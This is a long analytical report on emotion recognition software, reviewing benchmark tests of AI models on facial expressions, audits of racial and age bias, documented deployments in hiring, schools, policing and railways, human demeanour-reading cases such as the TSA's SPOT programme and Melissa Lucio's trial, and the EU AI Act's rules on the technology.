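General AI models have been tested against labels much more often than against self-reports. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 20 of these models 11,072 images from four standard test sets, with the possible emotions listed in the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 61.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 23.2 per cent, mainly because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. On RAF-DB the best general model, InternVL3-38B, reached 79 per cent, well below the 92 per cent of POSTER++, a specialised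 network. Specialised networks have an advantage because they learn from labels made by the same annotators who labelled the test.

Newer models do not always score higher. *Chehre* (2026) tested six models against people's ratings of 2,111 videos of facial expressions. Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, which the researchers ran with its reasoning switched off. The researchers described overall accuracy as low.

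The most favourable results come from the October 2026 study by Hallmen and colleagues. Eleven small open models rated five emotions in AI-generated portraits and agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. That result depended on asking about each emotion separately and using the probability of a "yes" as the rating. When the models wrote out their ratings as text instead, their average agreement with an expert fell from 0.553 to 0.425, below the 0.468 between two experts. Even with probabilities, the models' average agreement on anger was slightly lower than the experts'.

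A second expert is a lenient benchmark because each expert has personal quirks that no one else shares, while a model that has learned how people in general see a face avoids adding its own. For a stricter comparison, Hallmen and colleagues averaged three experts' ratings and checked them against the fourth's, which gave 0.563. Only GLM-4.6V-Flash was clearly better than that, and six of the eleven models were clearly worse.

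So by late 2026, even small models could match or beat a single expert at judging how a posed-looking face appears to others, at least for emotions that people agree on. This experiment tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may do better. Hume Face, a commercial product, scored 0.463 on the same test, about the same as a second expert.

On real photographs of posed expressions, the average gain from using probabilities was only three percentage points, and it disappeared when Hallmen and colleagues removed the neutral faces. The strong result on generated portraits may therefore not hold for images from an office camera.

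### Tests across cultures

If expressions or their meanings differ between societies, a program trained in one society should do worse in another. To test this, researchers need recordings that differ in culture but in little else, and such recordings are hard to find.

In *Beyond Universality*, Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) introduced GCC-FER, a dataset of 23,934 video clips in four groups: African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. Their best ordinary network recognised 56 per cent of expressions, averaged so that all seven categories counted equally. A network that also received the person's group as input, and adjusted its analysis to that group's typical muscle movements, reached 62 per cent. They conclude that accounting for culture reduces bias.

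But "culture" in this dataset means how a person looks. Two annotators and a program called DeepFace each judged ethnicity from the video, and a clip stayed in the dataset if two of the three agreed. Someone from Lagos and someone from a Black family in London would normally fall into the same group. DeepFace is also unreliable at this task. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports an accuracy of 68 per cent on a standard collection of faces.

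Singh and colleagues also used different sources for different groups, taking the African and South Asian clips from YouTube and the other two groups' clips from DFEW, a collection of film scenes. Neutral faces make up 35 per cent of the South Asian clips and 14 per cent of the East Asian ones. A network given each clip's group could use such differences to classify emotions more accurately without learning anything about how a culture expresses them. On DFEW, more than half of the improvement remained when the network used one average pattern of muscle movements for everybody, so much of the gain did not come from telling groups apart.

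Singh and colleagues also trained a separate network for each group. Recognition ranged from 58 per cent for South Asian clips to 63 per cent for Caucasian ones. They tested each network only on its own group's faces, so the results show which clips were harder to label, but not whether a program trained on one group would fail on another.

*Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (Freire-Obregón, Salas-Cáceres and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation. Ten software agents on a small grid each received the photographs of a single person, from either a Swedish collection of posed expressions or a collection showing ten Japanese women. Each agent learned to classify the expressions of its own person and those of its neighbours. In an evenly mixed population, the average F1 was between 0.70 and 0.75 for faces from an agent's own collection and about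 0.50 for faces from the other.

That is a large gap, but the two collections also differ in resolution, lighting and how the photographers obtained the poses. Two sets of Swedish photographs taken in different decades might also produce a gap, as AffectNet and RAF-DB did for Jamróz and colleagues. The simulation is more useful for showing how an average can mislead. When eight of the ten agents had Swedish faces, the overall score stayed fairly high because most encounters were among those eight, even though recognition between the two groups remained poor.

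A third test concerns depression, a condition rather than an emotion, which some developers also try to detect from the face. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 256 people in Germany, half of whom had a depressive disorder, and 275 interviews in English from an American dataset. The researchers' programs analysed action units, head position and gaze. They measured success by the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person without depression, where guessing gives 0.5.

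The best program trained on the German recordings scored 0.70 on the American ones, while a program trained on the American data scored 0.58 on new American interviews. Some facial signs of depression therefore seem to carry over between the two datasets. But 0.70 was the highest of seven results, the others ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, and the test set contained only 56 people. Programs trained on either dataset were weak at predicting the severity of depression in the other.

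In the other direction, one program trained on the American interviews scored a perfect 1.00 on German participants, but that test included no more than 13 people. The program ranked them correctly but put nearly all of them in the same category, because its cut-off point suited the American data. On the one larger German test set, the score was 0.57. The two datasets differ in task, language and method of diagnosis as well as culture, and Sadeghi and colleagues attribute most of the loss in performance to the difference in task.

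### Race, age, sex and disability

The best-known audit of racial bias in this software is Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Rhue ran about 400 photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smiles grew wider.

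Comparing people with similar smiles makes it harder to argue that the Black players simply looked less friendly. But the portraits showed only men in one profession, and Rhue compared only two racial groups.

Khan and Stinson extended the question to seven groups. They used FairFace, a collection whose race labels come from observers, to test two networks, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet. They then checked a sample of 2,650 results by eye to see whether each person was smiling or had a neutral face. The table covers people the networks had given a negative label (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust).

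| Observed race | Actually smiling (%) | Actually neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23 | 33 |
| Latino | 30 | 43 |
| Black | 33 | 51 |
| Indian | 35 | 54 |
| East Asian | 36 | 48 |
| Southeast Asian | 38 | 42 |

Among white people, more than half of the negative labels went to people who were smiling or neutral, and the share was higher in every other group in the table. For neutral faces, all the differences from white people were statistically significant, including that for Middle Eastern people, at 51 per cent. For smiling faces, the differences were not significant for Latino and Middle Eastern people.

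Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased program would give smiling people the same share of negative labels in every group, which is not quite right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gives a negative label to 5 per cent of smiling faces and 60 per cent of frowning ones, whatever the person's race. One group's pictures include 500 smiles and 200 frowns, so 25 of its 145 negative labels, or 17 per cent, go to smiling people. Another group's pictures include 800 smiles and 100 frowns, so 40 of its 100 negative labels, or 40 per cent, go to smiling people, although the program treats both groups identically.

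To rule this out, auditors would need to count how many of the smiling people in each group received a negative label. The audit still adds to the evidence of racial bias, because it used different software and pictures from Rhue's study and found a difference in the same direction. It does not establish how large the bias is.

Age has received less attention. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems on photographs of men and women in three age groups. In both 2019 and 2020, all four were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older ones. There was little or no difference between men and women. One possible reason for the age gap is that programs trained mainly on younger faces misclassify the lines and folds of older faces as muscle movements.

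None of these three audits examined disability. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and a stroke or facial palsy can leave one side of the face still. Sadeghi and colleagues note that depression can also make a face less expressive. A program that bases its scores on smiling could rate a person with one of these conditions as unfriendly or uninterested in every interview.

### How a gap arises

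Biased labels can produce unequal results even when every group is well represented in the training data. Khan and Stinson cite research finding that people judge expressions more negatively when they see the person as being of a different race, and that observers are more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. If annotators label 10 of every 100 neutral white faces as angry, but 20 of every 100 neutral Black faces, a program trained on their labels will tend to do the same.

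A test that uses labels from the same annotators cannot reveal their bias, because a program that copied them exactly would score 100 per cent. A fairer program that called 10 in 100 neutral faces angry in both groups would be marked wrong on 10 of every 100 Black faces, where its answers differ from the labels. A developer who picks the program with the highest score would therefore choose the biased one. Adding more pictures labelled by the same people would only help the program copy their bias more closely.

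Uneven samples can cause a gap in accuracy between groups even if every label is fair. Only 4 per cent of the dataset images that Khan and Stinson examined showed people with the darkest skin tones. Training usually reduces the average error over all pictures. If the error rate for a group that makes up 4 per cent of the pictures rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises by 0.8 percentage points. A one-point fall in the error rate for everyone else more than offsets this, so training may favour a program that makes far more errors on the small group.

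More pictures of the underrepresented group would help with uneven samples, but correcting biased labels requires different annotators or an independent record of what the people felt. Khan and Stinson could not tell how much each cause contributed, because their sample had too few dark-skinned people to check the labels on their pictures for bias. Both causes may be present at once, in which case developers who collect more pictures of the group but use the same annotators could make the sample more even while adding more biased labels.

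### What a test for hiring or policing would need

Before testing anything, a vendor has to say exactly what its software detects. "Recognises stress" could mean that a person looks stressed to others, reports feeling stressed, or will cope badly with the job. Agreement with annotators can support only the first claim. To test the second, researchers would need to ask people how they feel several times during the interview, with no penalty for honest answers. To test the third, they would need to hire people without looking at the software's scores, then compare those scores with later performance ratings from managers who had not seen the scores.

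Accuracy is harder to test in policing, because people with hostile intentions will not report them. Volunteers who play smugglers in experiments have less to lose than real smugglers and may behave differently. To support a claim that its software detects intent, a vendor would need cases in which investigators established the truth by other means. These would have to include people the software did not flag, because if officers search only the people it flags, nobody will learn how many it missed.

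The recordings should come from the setting where the customer will use the software, with the same cameras and ordinary lighting, and without anyone asking people to be expressive. Applicants try to look confident and travellers may be tired, so laboratory results are not enough. Researchers should also count the people whose faces the software could not analyse, because leaving them out makes the product look more dependable than it is. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, they made up a quarter of the participants.

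The software should then have to beat simpler methods, such as giving everyone the most common answer or using what is already known about the situation, for example whether the interviewer has just asked a hostile question. An employer could also ask the applicant. If adding the face to this information does not improve the prediction, there is no reason to record the face. Hallmen and colleagues recommend scoring human experts and such trivial predictors in the same way as the models, and publishing the prompt and the scoring rule. The vendor should fix the prompt, the scoring rule, the software version and the cut-off for a positive result before independent researchers collect the test data.

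Groups need separate results, and the comparison has to be between people in the same true state: among applicants who were not stressed, how many did the software call stressed in each group? This requires large samples. Suppose that a program detects about 80 per cent of stressed people and researchers want to know that figure to within five percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. The number of stressed people they need is

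1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If one applicant in ten is stressed, each group must include about 2,460 applicants. Testing groups defined by race, age, sex and disability together would require far more. Dragut and colleagues' 20 participants and van Elburg and colleagues' 24 usable faces are far too few.

Finally, researchers have to work out what share of positive results would be correct, given how common the target is in real use. Suppose software detected 90 per cent of travellers with hostile intentions and wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of everyone else, which is much better than any result in this section. If 100 travellers in a million were hostile, it would flag 90 of them along with 9,999 innocent people. If officers stopped everyone it flagged, fewer than one in a hundred of those stopped would be a threat. If the 1 per cent were an average and the rate for one ethnic group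 were 3 per cent, members of that group would be wrongly stopped at three times the average rate.

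## Emotion recognition in use and the harm on record

Few organisations that use emotion recognition software have published tests of that kind. Most of what is publicly known about its effects on people comes from complaints, journalists, disclosed documents and interviews with workers. The strongest evidence would show that the software's output changed a decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. More often, the record shows only that an organisation ran the software, not what it did with the results. Some people who have worked or studied under such systems say they were harmed. The weakest evidence is prediction, including the fears of people who have never been monitored.

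### Job interviews

HireVue, a Salt Lake City company, sells software that employers use to run and score video interviews. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC's *In re HireVue* summarises the complaint. HireVue had said that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including the applicant's intonation and "emotions", and its algorithms used these data to predict "employability". Facial expressions determined 10 to 30 per cent of the score, and language determined the rest. More than 700 employers used the company's assessments, and applicants could not see their scores.

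EPIC also accused HireVue of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition. The Commission's definition of the term, as EPIC quotes it, includes software that predicts expressions or emotions from the geometry of a face. HireVue may have meant only that it did not identify anyone from their face.

HireVue trained its models on data about an employer's best performers, so a model could use any facial movement that correlated with good performance, without having to classify an applicant as angry or happy. It could work even if Ekman's theory were wrong, provided that people's facial movements in a short interview correlate with how well they later do the job.

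HireVue says in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs visual analysis had "far less correlation to job performance" than other parts of the assessment. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Fortune (2021) that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 per cent to a model's predictive power, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said this contribution wasn't worth the concern it caused about bias.

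Facial expressions may still have had more than a small effect on applicants, despite those small figures. Suppose that words count for 80 points of a score and the face for 20. One applicant gets 64 for words and 6 for the face, a total of 70. Another gives weaker answers but ranks higher, with 58 for words and 14 for the face, a total of 72. If the facial score is almost useless for predicting performance, the employer has probably passed over the better applicant. But the two sets of figures may describe different versions of the software, so they cannot be combined to estimate how often this happened.

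According to Maurer (2021), HireVue said it ended facial analysis in March 2020. The company's own statement is narrower, saying that it removed the feature from all new assessments early that year because software had become better at analysing language. It did not announce the change until January 2021. EPIC (2021) pointed out that this was a year after EPIC's complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. According to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), the company continued to analyse intonation and behaviour.

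HireVue also published the conclusion of an outside audit by the firm ORCAA, which found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one assessment, for people early in their careers. Fairness between groups is also separate from accuracy, since a program that scored everyone at random would treat all groups alike.

By early 2021 HireVue had hosted more than 19 million video interviews, including some without facial scoring. EPIC alleged that many applicants had lost opportunities because of the assessments, but it identified none of them in its summary. No public record shows that the facial score led an employer to wrongly reject a particular applicant.

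The closest case concerns three make-up artists in Britain who worked for MAC, a subsidiary of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. The company told them to reapply for their jobs. The Times' *Payout for Estée Lauder women ‘sacked by algorithm’* (2022) reports that the company then made them redundant, partly on the basis of a HireVue interview in which software assessed their answers and expressions. Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being ‘sacked by algorithm’* (2022) adds that none of the three had received a warning about her performance. They took legal action, and the company settled out of court.

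The software's output therefore contributed to a decision that led to people losing their jobs. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022), Estée Lauder argued that the interview accounted for only 1 per cent of the decision and that a person had done the rest. Even 1 per cent can matter when candidates are almost level. But because the case was settled, there was no ruling on whether the women would otherwise have kept their jobs, or on whether their expressions affected their scores.

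### Calls, doors and moods at work

Call centres are an easy place to monitor emotion because every conversation already passes through a computer. In *A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss*, Kevin Roose (2019) described software from Cogito that analysed agents' voices during calls at the insurer MetLife. An agent who spoke too fast saw a speedometer icon, one who sounded sleepy saw a coffee cup, and one who did not sound empathetic enough saw a heart. Supervisors could follow the results on a dashboard.

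MetLife used the program with 1,500 employees and said that customer satisfaction had risen by 13 per cent. The speedometer alone could have caused the rise, since callers may prefer agents who speak more slowly, even if the program cannot recognise empathy. To tell, MetLife would have to compare agents who saw every prompt with agents who saw only those about speed. Although the deployment is well documented, there is no good record of whether low empathy scores affected anyone's pay or job.

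In 2020 a Canon subsidiary installed doors at its Beijing office that opened when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News. The link between face and decision was unusually clear, because the software's output determined whether the door opened. An employee could open it with a false smile, so the system enforced a display of happiness without establishing that anyone was happy.

Products for monitoring mood continued to appear in 2026, including a ring for tracking emotional health that was exhibited in Shanghai in July. Exhibiting a product is not evidence that employers have bought it, let alone that they use its output to manage staff.

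For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and the University of Michigan's Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers about such monitoring. Many saw it as a deep intrusion into their privacy and thought it would increase their emotional labour, the effort of showing the feelings that a job demands. Some expected to put on the right face or voice for the software to keep their real feelings private.

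If workers do this, the software's readings become less informative. A tired employee who knows that the software scores cheerfulness has a reason to act cheerful, which is also tiring and leaves the employer with a record of cheerful staff. A wellbeing program could then miss the people it was supposed to help.

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 395 American adults. Of these, 32 per cent experienced or expected no benefit to themselves, and 51 per cent worried about privacy. Another concern was how employers would use the results: 36 per cent feared that they would accept wrong inferences at face value, and 33 per cent that they would make unjust decisions. Some respondents saw possible benefits for safety and wellbeing. One person with several health conditions thought that knowing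 they were being analysed would itself damage their mental health.

These studies establish that many workers object to emotion monitoring, and why. They are weaker evidence of its effects on people, because the survey covered anticipated as well as current use, and someone who has never worked under such a system can only predict that it would cause them stress. That prediction still has some basis, because a worker who believes that a program is judging every expression may suffer whether or not the program is accurate.

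### Attention in the classroom

In 2018 Hangzhou No. 11 High School in eastern China attracted international attention with classroom cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds. According to Chinese press reports, the software sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and upset. It also recorded whether they were reading, writing or asleep, and alerted the teacher when a pupil seemed inattentive. One pupil told reporters that they no longer dared to let their mind wander. This first-hand account shows that pupils behave differently when they know about the cameras, which the school might have called a success, but it doesn't show that the software can tell who is paying attention.

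In Hong Kong, the company Find Solution AI sold a learning program called 4 Little Trees, which analysed children's faces through their computer cameras while they worked at home. Milly Chan (2021) reported in CNN's *This AI reads children's emotions as they learn* that 83 schools were using it. The company said that pupils who learned with the program did 10 per cent better in exams. That figure does not separate the effect of the emotion recognition from that of the additional practice the program gave children. Schools that buy extra software may also have keener teachers or richer parents, which could explain some of the difference.

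Luján-Mora (2025) makes a similar claim about a system that detects students' emotions within Moodle, a widely used online learning platform. The system had a precision of 87 per cent, and participation rose by 15 per cent and average academic performance by 12 per cent. It analyses students on their own phones, tablets and laptops, so sensitive data need not be sent to a central server.

The precision figure measures only agreement with emotion labels. The gains in participation and performance are more relevant to a school, but they could have other causes. Students may work harder when they know software is monitoring them, and teachers may give more help during a trial. A convincing test would give every class the same platform but randomly assign some classes, without telling them, to a version that produces random emotion labels. If both groups improved equally, the emotion detection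 would have contributed nothing.

Processing faces on a student's device protects the recordings from theft or misuse elsewhere. It does less for privacy if the teacher still receives a label such as "bored", which the student may care about more than the recording it came from.

Some American schools have instead used microphones designed to detect aggression. In *Aggression Detectors* (2019), Jack Gillum and Jeff Kao tested one such system for the news organisation ProPublica. Laughter and coughing sometimes set it off, while some screams did not. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) cites this investigation as one reason to ban emotion recognition completely. The test is good evidence that the detector made errors, but it does not show that a school punished anyone because of one.

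### Police stations, borders and railways

Public authorities have tested systems that infer emotion, deception or aggression, usually saying little publicly about the results. The table covers four that journalists made public. Jane Wakefield (2021) reported on Xinjiang in the BBC's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*. Ryan Gallagher and Ludovica Jona (2019) investigated the border trials in The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. Matt Burgess reported the two British cases in articles for Wired in 2024.

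| Place | What the software was meant to infer | Known consequence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police stations in Xinjiang, China | A negative or anxious state of mind | Unknown | An anonymous engineer's account and photographs |
| Border trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia | Deception | No refusal of entry, because the travellers were volunteers | Project publications and a journalist's own test |
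| Eight large railway stations in Britain | Age, sex and emotion | None known for any passenger | Internal documents |
| Willesden Green station, London Underground | Aggression, among many other things | Alerts to staff | Internal documents |

The engineer in Xinjiang said he had installed the cameras in police stations. He showed the BBC photographs of five Uyghur detainees and said the authorities had tested the system on them. It analysed small changes in facial expression and skin pores and presented the result as a pie chart, with a red segment for negative or anxious feelings. The engineer said the police used the system for "pre-judgement without any credible evidence". The Chinese embassy in London did not respond directly to the claims about the software.

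This is the most serious allegation in the table, because a detainee in Xinjiang has little chance to challenge anything the police conclude. The allegation rests largely on one person whom outsiders cannot question. Even if the account is accurate, it does not establish whether the police held anyone longer or treated anyone differently because of a chart. Detainees have good reason to be anxious, so even a correct reading of anxiety would not be evidence of guilt.

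The border trials were part of iBorderCtrl, a research project that received about €4.5 million from the European Union and ended in 2019. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions on a webcam, while software looked for tiny facial movements that its developers associated with lying. In an early experiment with 32 people, some telling the truth and some playing a role, the software was right about three times in four. At that rate, it would wrongly suspect roughly one honest traveller in four.

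Jona tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered 16 questions honestly. It classified four answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer said the system had suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. Jona learned the details only after making a legal request for her data. Her case is a documented example of a machine wrongly classifying honest answers as false, but she suffered no penalty, and one trial cannot establish an error rate.

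In trials, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, placed cameras near ticket barriers and sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software. The software estimated each person's age range and sex and whether they looked happy, sad or angry. Burgess described the trials in *Amazon-Powered AI Cameras Used to Detect Emotions of Unwitting UK Train Passengers*. Documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch suggested that Network Rail could use the results to measure satisfaction and increase income from advertising and shops. A company working on the trials said that this analysis had stopped before the trials ended and that nobody had stored the images.

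The harm on record is that people did not know a program was assessing their emotions. No passenger is known to have missed a train or been questioned because of its readings. Whether that harm is serious depends on how much someone values moving through a station unexamined, regardless of how accurate the software was.

The Underground trial tested software for detecting people on the tracks, fare evasion and many other events from October 2022 to September 2023. It produced more than 44,000 alerts, of which staff received 19,000 in real time. The developers lacked enough examples to train the software to recognise aggression, so it detected raised arms instead, and staff could raise their arms to call for help. A raised arm is easier to check than someone's state of mind, but the software would presumably also flag a passenger waving to a friend.

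Prisons may be a larger market. The Chinese company Taigusys told The Guardian in 2021 that its emotion recognition systems were in about 300 prisons and detention centres, and that they helped to prevent violence and suicide there. Both the scale and the benefit are the company's own claims. The benefit could be tested by comparing rates of violence before and after installation with those in similar prisons that had no system.

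### Human readers at the airport and in court

People also make consequential decisions by reading faces and behaviour without software. Two American cases are documented much more fully than the AI systems. They show how a judgement about demeanour can enter an official process, though neither is evidence of an error by a machine.

The US Transportation Security Administration ran a programme at airports called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which drew partly on Ekman's work. Officers watched passengers for more than 90 signs of stress, fear or deception and sent those who showed enough of them for extra screening. In some cases they then called the police.

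The US Government Accountability Office audited the programme in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). The TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007. The auditors reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, and found that people detect lies from behaviour only slightly better than chance, at about 54 per cent. They also found that officers at different airports referred passengers at very different rates. Of 25 officers they interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective.

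At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They passed about 8,700 of these on to the police, who arrested 365, or one for every 167 referrals. An arrest does not prove that the officer had read the passenger correctly, because the police might find an outstanding warrant or a false document on someone who was nervous about flying. The agency also had no comparable figures for passengers stopped at random on the same days.

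The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation to limit funding. The agency later reduced its list to 36 signs, and the auditors reported in 2017 that it still lacked valid evidence for 28 of them. The delays harmed passengers, and the audit gives good reason to think that officers delayed many people who posed no threat.

Demeanour also featured in the Texas murder trial of Melissa Lucio, who remains on death row. Her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, died in February 2007, and police questioned Lucio for about five hours that night. Prosecutors argued that she had beaten Mariah to death. Lucio's defence was that a fall down a flight of stairs two days earlier had killed Mariah.

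Victor Escalon, a Texas Ranger who had questioned Lucio, told the jury that she had kept her head down and avoided eye contact. "Right there and then, I knew she did something", he testified. In his view, someone hiding the truth slouches and looks away, while an honest suspect gets upset and asks for a lawyer, a difference he called "black and white".

The defence wanted a psychologist and a social worker to offer another explanation for Lucio's flat manner and compliance. Both experts attributed them to a lifetime of abuse by men, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Ellis, Franco and colleagues, 2021), Lucio's request to the US Supreme Court. The trial judge excluded the social worker as unqualified and the psychologist's testimony as irrelevant. The jury heard Escalon's interpretation but not theirs, and convicted Lucio in July 2008.

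The case against Lucio included much more than her demeanour. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recorded in 2021 that Lucio had told investigators she spanked Mariah "real hard" and had once bitten her. She denied hitting Mariah on the head or killing her. A medical examiner also testified that an accidental fall could not explain the injuries.

However, the reading of her demeanour may have influenced the other evidence. Writing on Newswise, the psychologist Saul Kassin argues that the police decided almost at once that Lucio was guilty and treated more than 100 denials as lies. They then shouted at her and made her look at photographs of her dead daughter. If an early misjudgement led to that pressure, and the pressure led to false admissions, then the body language and the confession presented to the jury both reflected the same mistake. A false alert from software could have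 the same effect on officers who see it before questioning a suspect.

In 2024 the judge who presided over the original trial recommended that a higher court overturn the conviction. The *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* of the 138th Judicial District Court of Cameron County, Texas declared Escalon's testimony false and credited a sworn statement by Lisa Feldman Barrett that no single set of physical signals expresses guilt or innocence in all people and situations. The judge found a reasonable likelihood that the false testimony had affected the jury. He also found that prosecutors had withheld evidence supporting the account of a fall, and that new medical evidence could explain Mariah's bruises.

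The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected these conclusions on 24 September 2026. The vote was five to four, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026). In an unsigned opinion, the court declined to adopt "any of the habeas court's findings and conclusions" (quoted in Runnels, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*, 2026). The majority considered them one-sided and often unsupported. One dissenting judge pointed out that prosecutors themselves had conceded withholding material evidence. Lucio's lawyers said they would turn to the federal courts.

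The case is therefore not an established wrongful conviction, and the courts have not accepted that Escalon's testimony was false. But the ruling provides no scientific support for reading guilt from a slumped posture. The jury in this capital trial heard a confident reading of the defendant's demeanour, while the judge excluded the experts who would have disputed it.

### Why errors are hard to trace

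Lawyers can argue about the Lucio case because they can examine what Escalon said and which signs he relied on. People whose faces a program has scored rarely have anything comparable to examine. No public inquiry or court has established that a wrong reading of a face in any of the AI deployments described here caused a particular person to lose a job, a school place or their liberty.

That gap has several causes. Passengers at the railway stations did not know about the analysis, so none could complain of a wrong result. HireVue's applicants knew they were being recorded but could not see their scores. Even people who learn their score may not know how much of it came from their face, and EPIC alleged that some of HireVue's algorithms were opaque to the company itself. MIT Technology Review pointed out that bias is also very difficult to prove when companies release neither their data nor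 an explanation of how their algorithms work.

The parties sometimes disagree about whether software scored an interview. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had refused a promotion after a HireVue interview. The complaint concerned speech recognition, not emotion recognition. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment, which an applicant has no way to check.

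Information about research projects can also be hard to obtain. A member of the European Parliament went to court seeking internal documents from iBorderCtrl, a publicly funded project, after the EU's research agency withheld parts of them to protect commercial interests. Much of the material needed to judge the project stayed private.

An employer or vendor could close much of this gap without publishing its code. It could keep the inputs to each decision, recalculate every score without the facial component, and count how many people who failed would have passed. That would identify the decisions that depended on the face. Showing that those decisions were mistakes would also require a test against later job performance.

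Until someone does this, the lack of proven cases is weak evidence that the software is harmless, and it does not support the claim that many people have lost jobs because of it. The errors that researchers have measured, including higher rates of negative labels for Black faces, make wrongful decisions likely wherever organisations act on the output, but no one knows how many there have been.

### The case for using it

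Defenders of the technology argue that the alternative is often a person who also judges faces badly. HireVue marketed its assessments as a way to remove bias from hiring. The records of SPOT and of Lucio's trial lend this argument some support, since the people involved were confident in their judgements with little scientific basis. But replacing a person with a program helps only if the program is more accurate or fairer. A program's errors can also reach far more applicants than one biased interviewer meets, because hundreds of employers can use the same program.

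In cars, the strongest argument for these systems is safety. Cameras that detect closing eyelids or a turned head can warn drivers before they fall asleep or drift out of their lane. Engineers can test such a system against measured lapses in attention, without assuming that any expression reveals an emotion. The EU requires new cars to have drowsiness warnings. The driving-simulator study found much weaker support for systems said to recognise fear or discomfort.

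In medicine, facial expressions can help carers assess pain when a patient cannot speak. PainChek, an Australian app for people with dementia, uses a camera to detect facial movements associated with pain. A carer who knows the patient adds observations of their voice, movement and behaviour before the app calculates a score. The carer can also check the result by giving pain relief and seeing whether the patient settles. Detecting depression is harder to defend on present evidence, since the programs tested across German and American recordings did only moderately well.

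Some people find it hard to interpret other people's expressions, and software may help them practise. *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Voss, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 71 children aged 6 to 12. All received their usual therapy. Forty also trained at home with smart glasses that named the expression on a family member's face, for 20 minutes, four times a week, over six weeks.

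The children with the glasses improved more on a measure of social skills based on their parents' answers. Three other main measures showed no statistically reliable difference. The parents knew which children had the glasses, which may have made their answers more favourable. Still, this is better evidence of benefit than the schools or call centres have produced, because the researchers assigned children to groups at random. The task also suits what the software can do, since a child who wants to know how an expression looks to others needs only perceived emotion.

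AI companions and therapy programs use emotional cues to choose a reply. Hume AI, for example, sells a voice system that responds to the speaker's tone. If it mistakes tiredness for sadness, the user can correct it in the next sentence, so a single error usually does little harm. The risk is greater when someone in distress sounds calm, or when a company stores its guesses about a user's mood and uses them to sell something. These are predicted harms, and the public record does not show how often either has happened.

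Vendors also appeal to consent, which is a good justification when people can refuse without losing anything and can see what the program reports, as a family using the glasses at home can. A job applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job, and EPIC objected that HireVue gave applicants no way to opt out. Schoolchildren have little say in what their school installs. Nobody asked the passengers in the British stations for consent, so they could not refuse.

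## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 (European Union, 2024), bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education. Lawmakers gave the weak science behind these systems as one reason for the ban. Elsewhere, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people affected since 2 August 2026. For example, a railway company must tell passengers if it estimates their emotions from camera images. The Act will impose further duties on these uses from December 2027. It also applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU.

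### The line between a smile and happiness

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. Voice recordings and pulse measurements can count too. EU data protection law also requires that the data make it possible to identify a particular person, but the AI Act does not. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules by showing that its software does not identify the people whose faces it analyses.

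EU laws begin with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the binding articles. The European Union's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* gives eleven examples of emotions and intentions, including five of Ekman's six basic emotions. The sixth, fear, is missing, but the list is only illustrative, so the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system presumably covers software that claims to detect fear. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an app that only estimates pain, such as PainChek, is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

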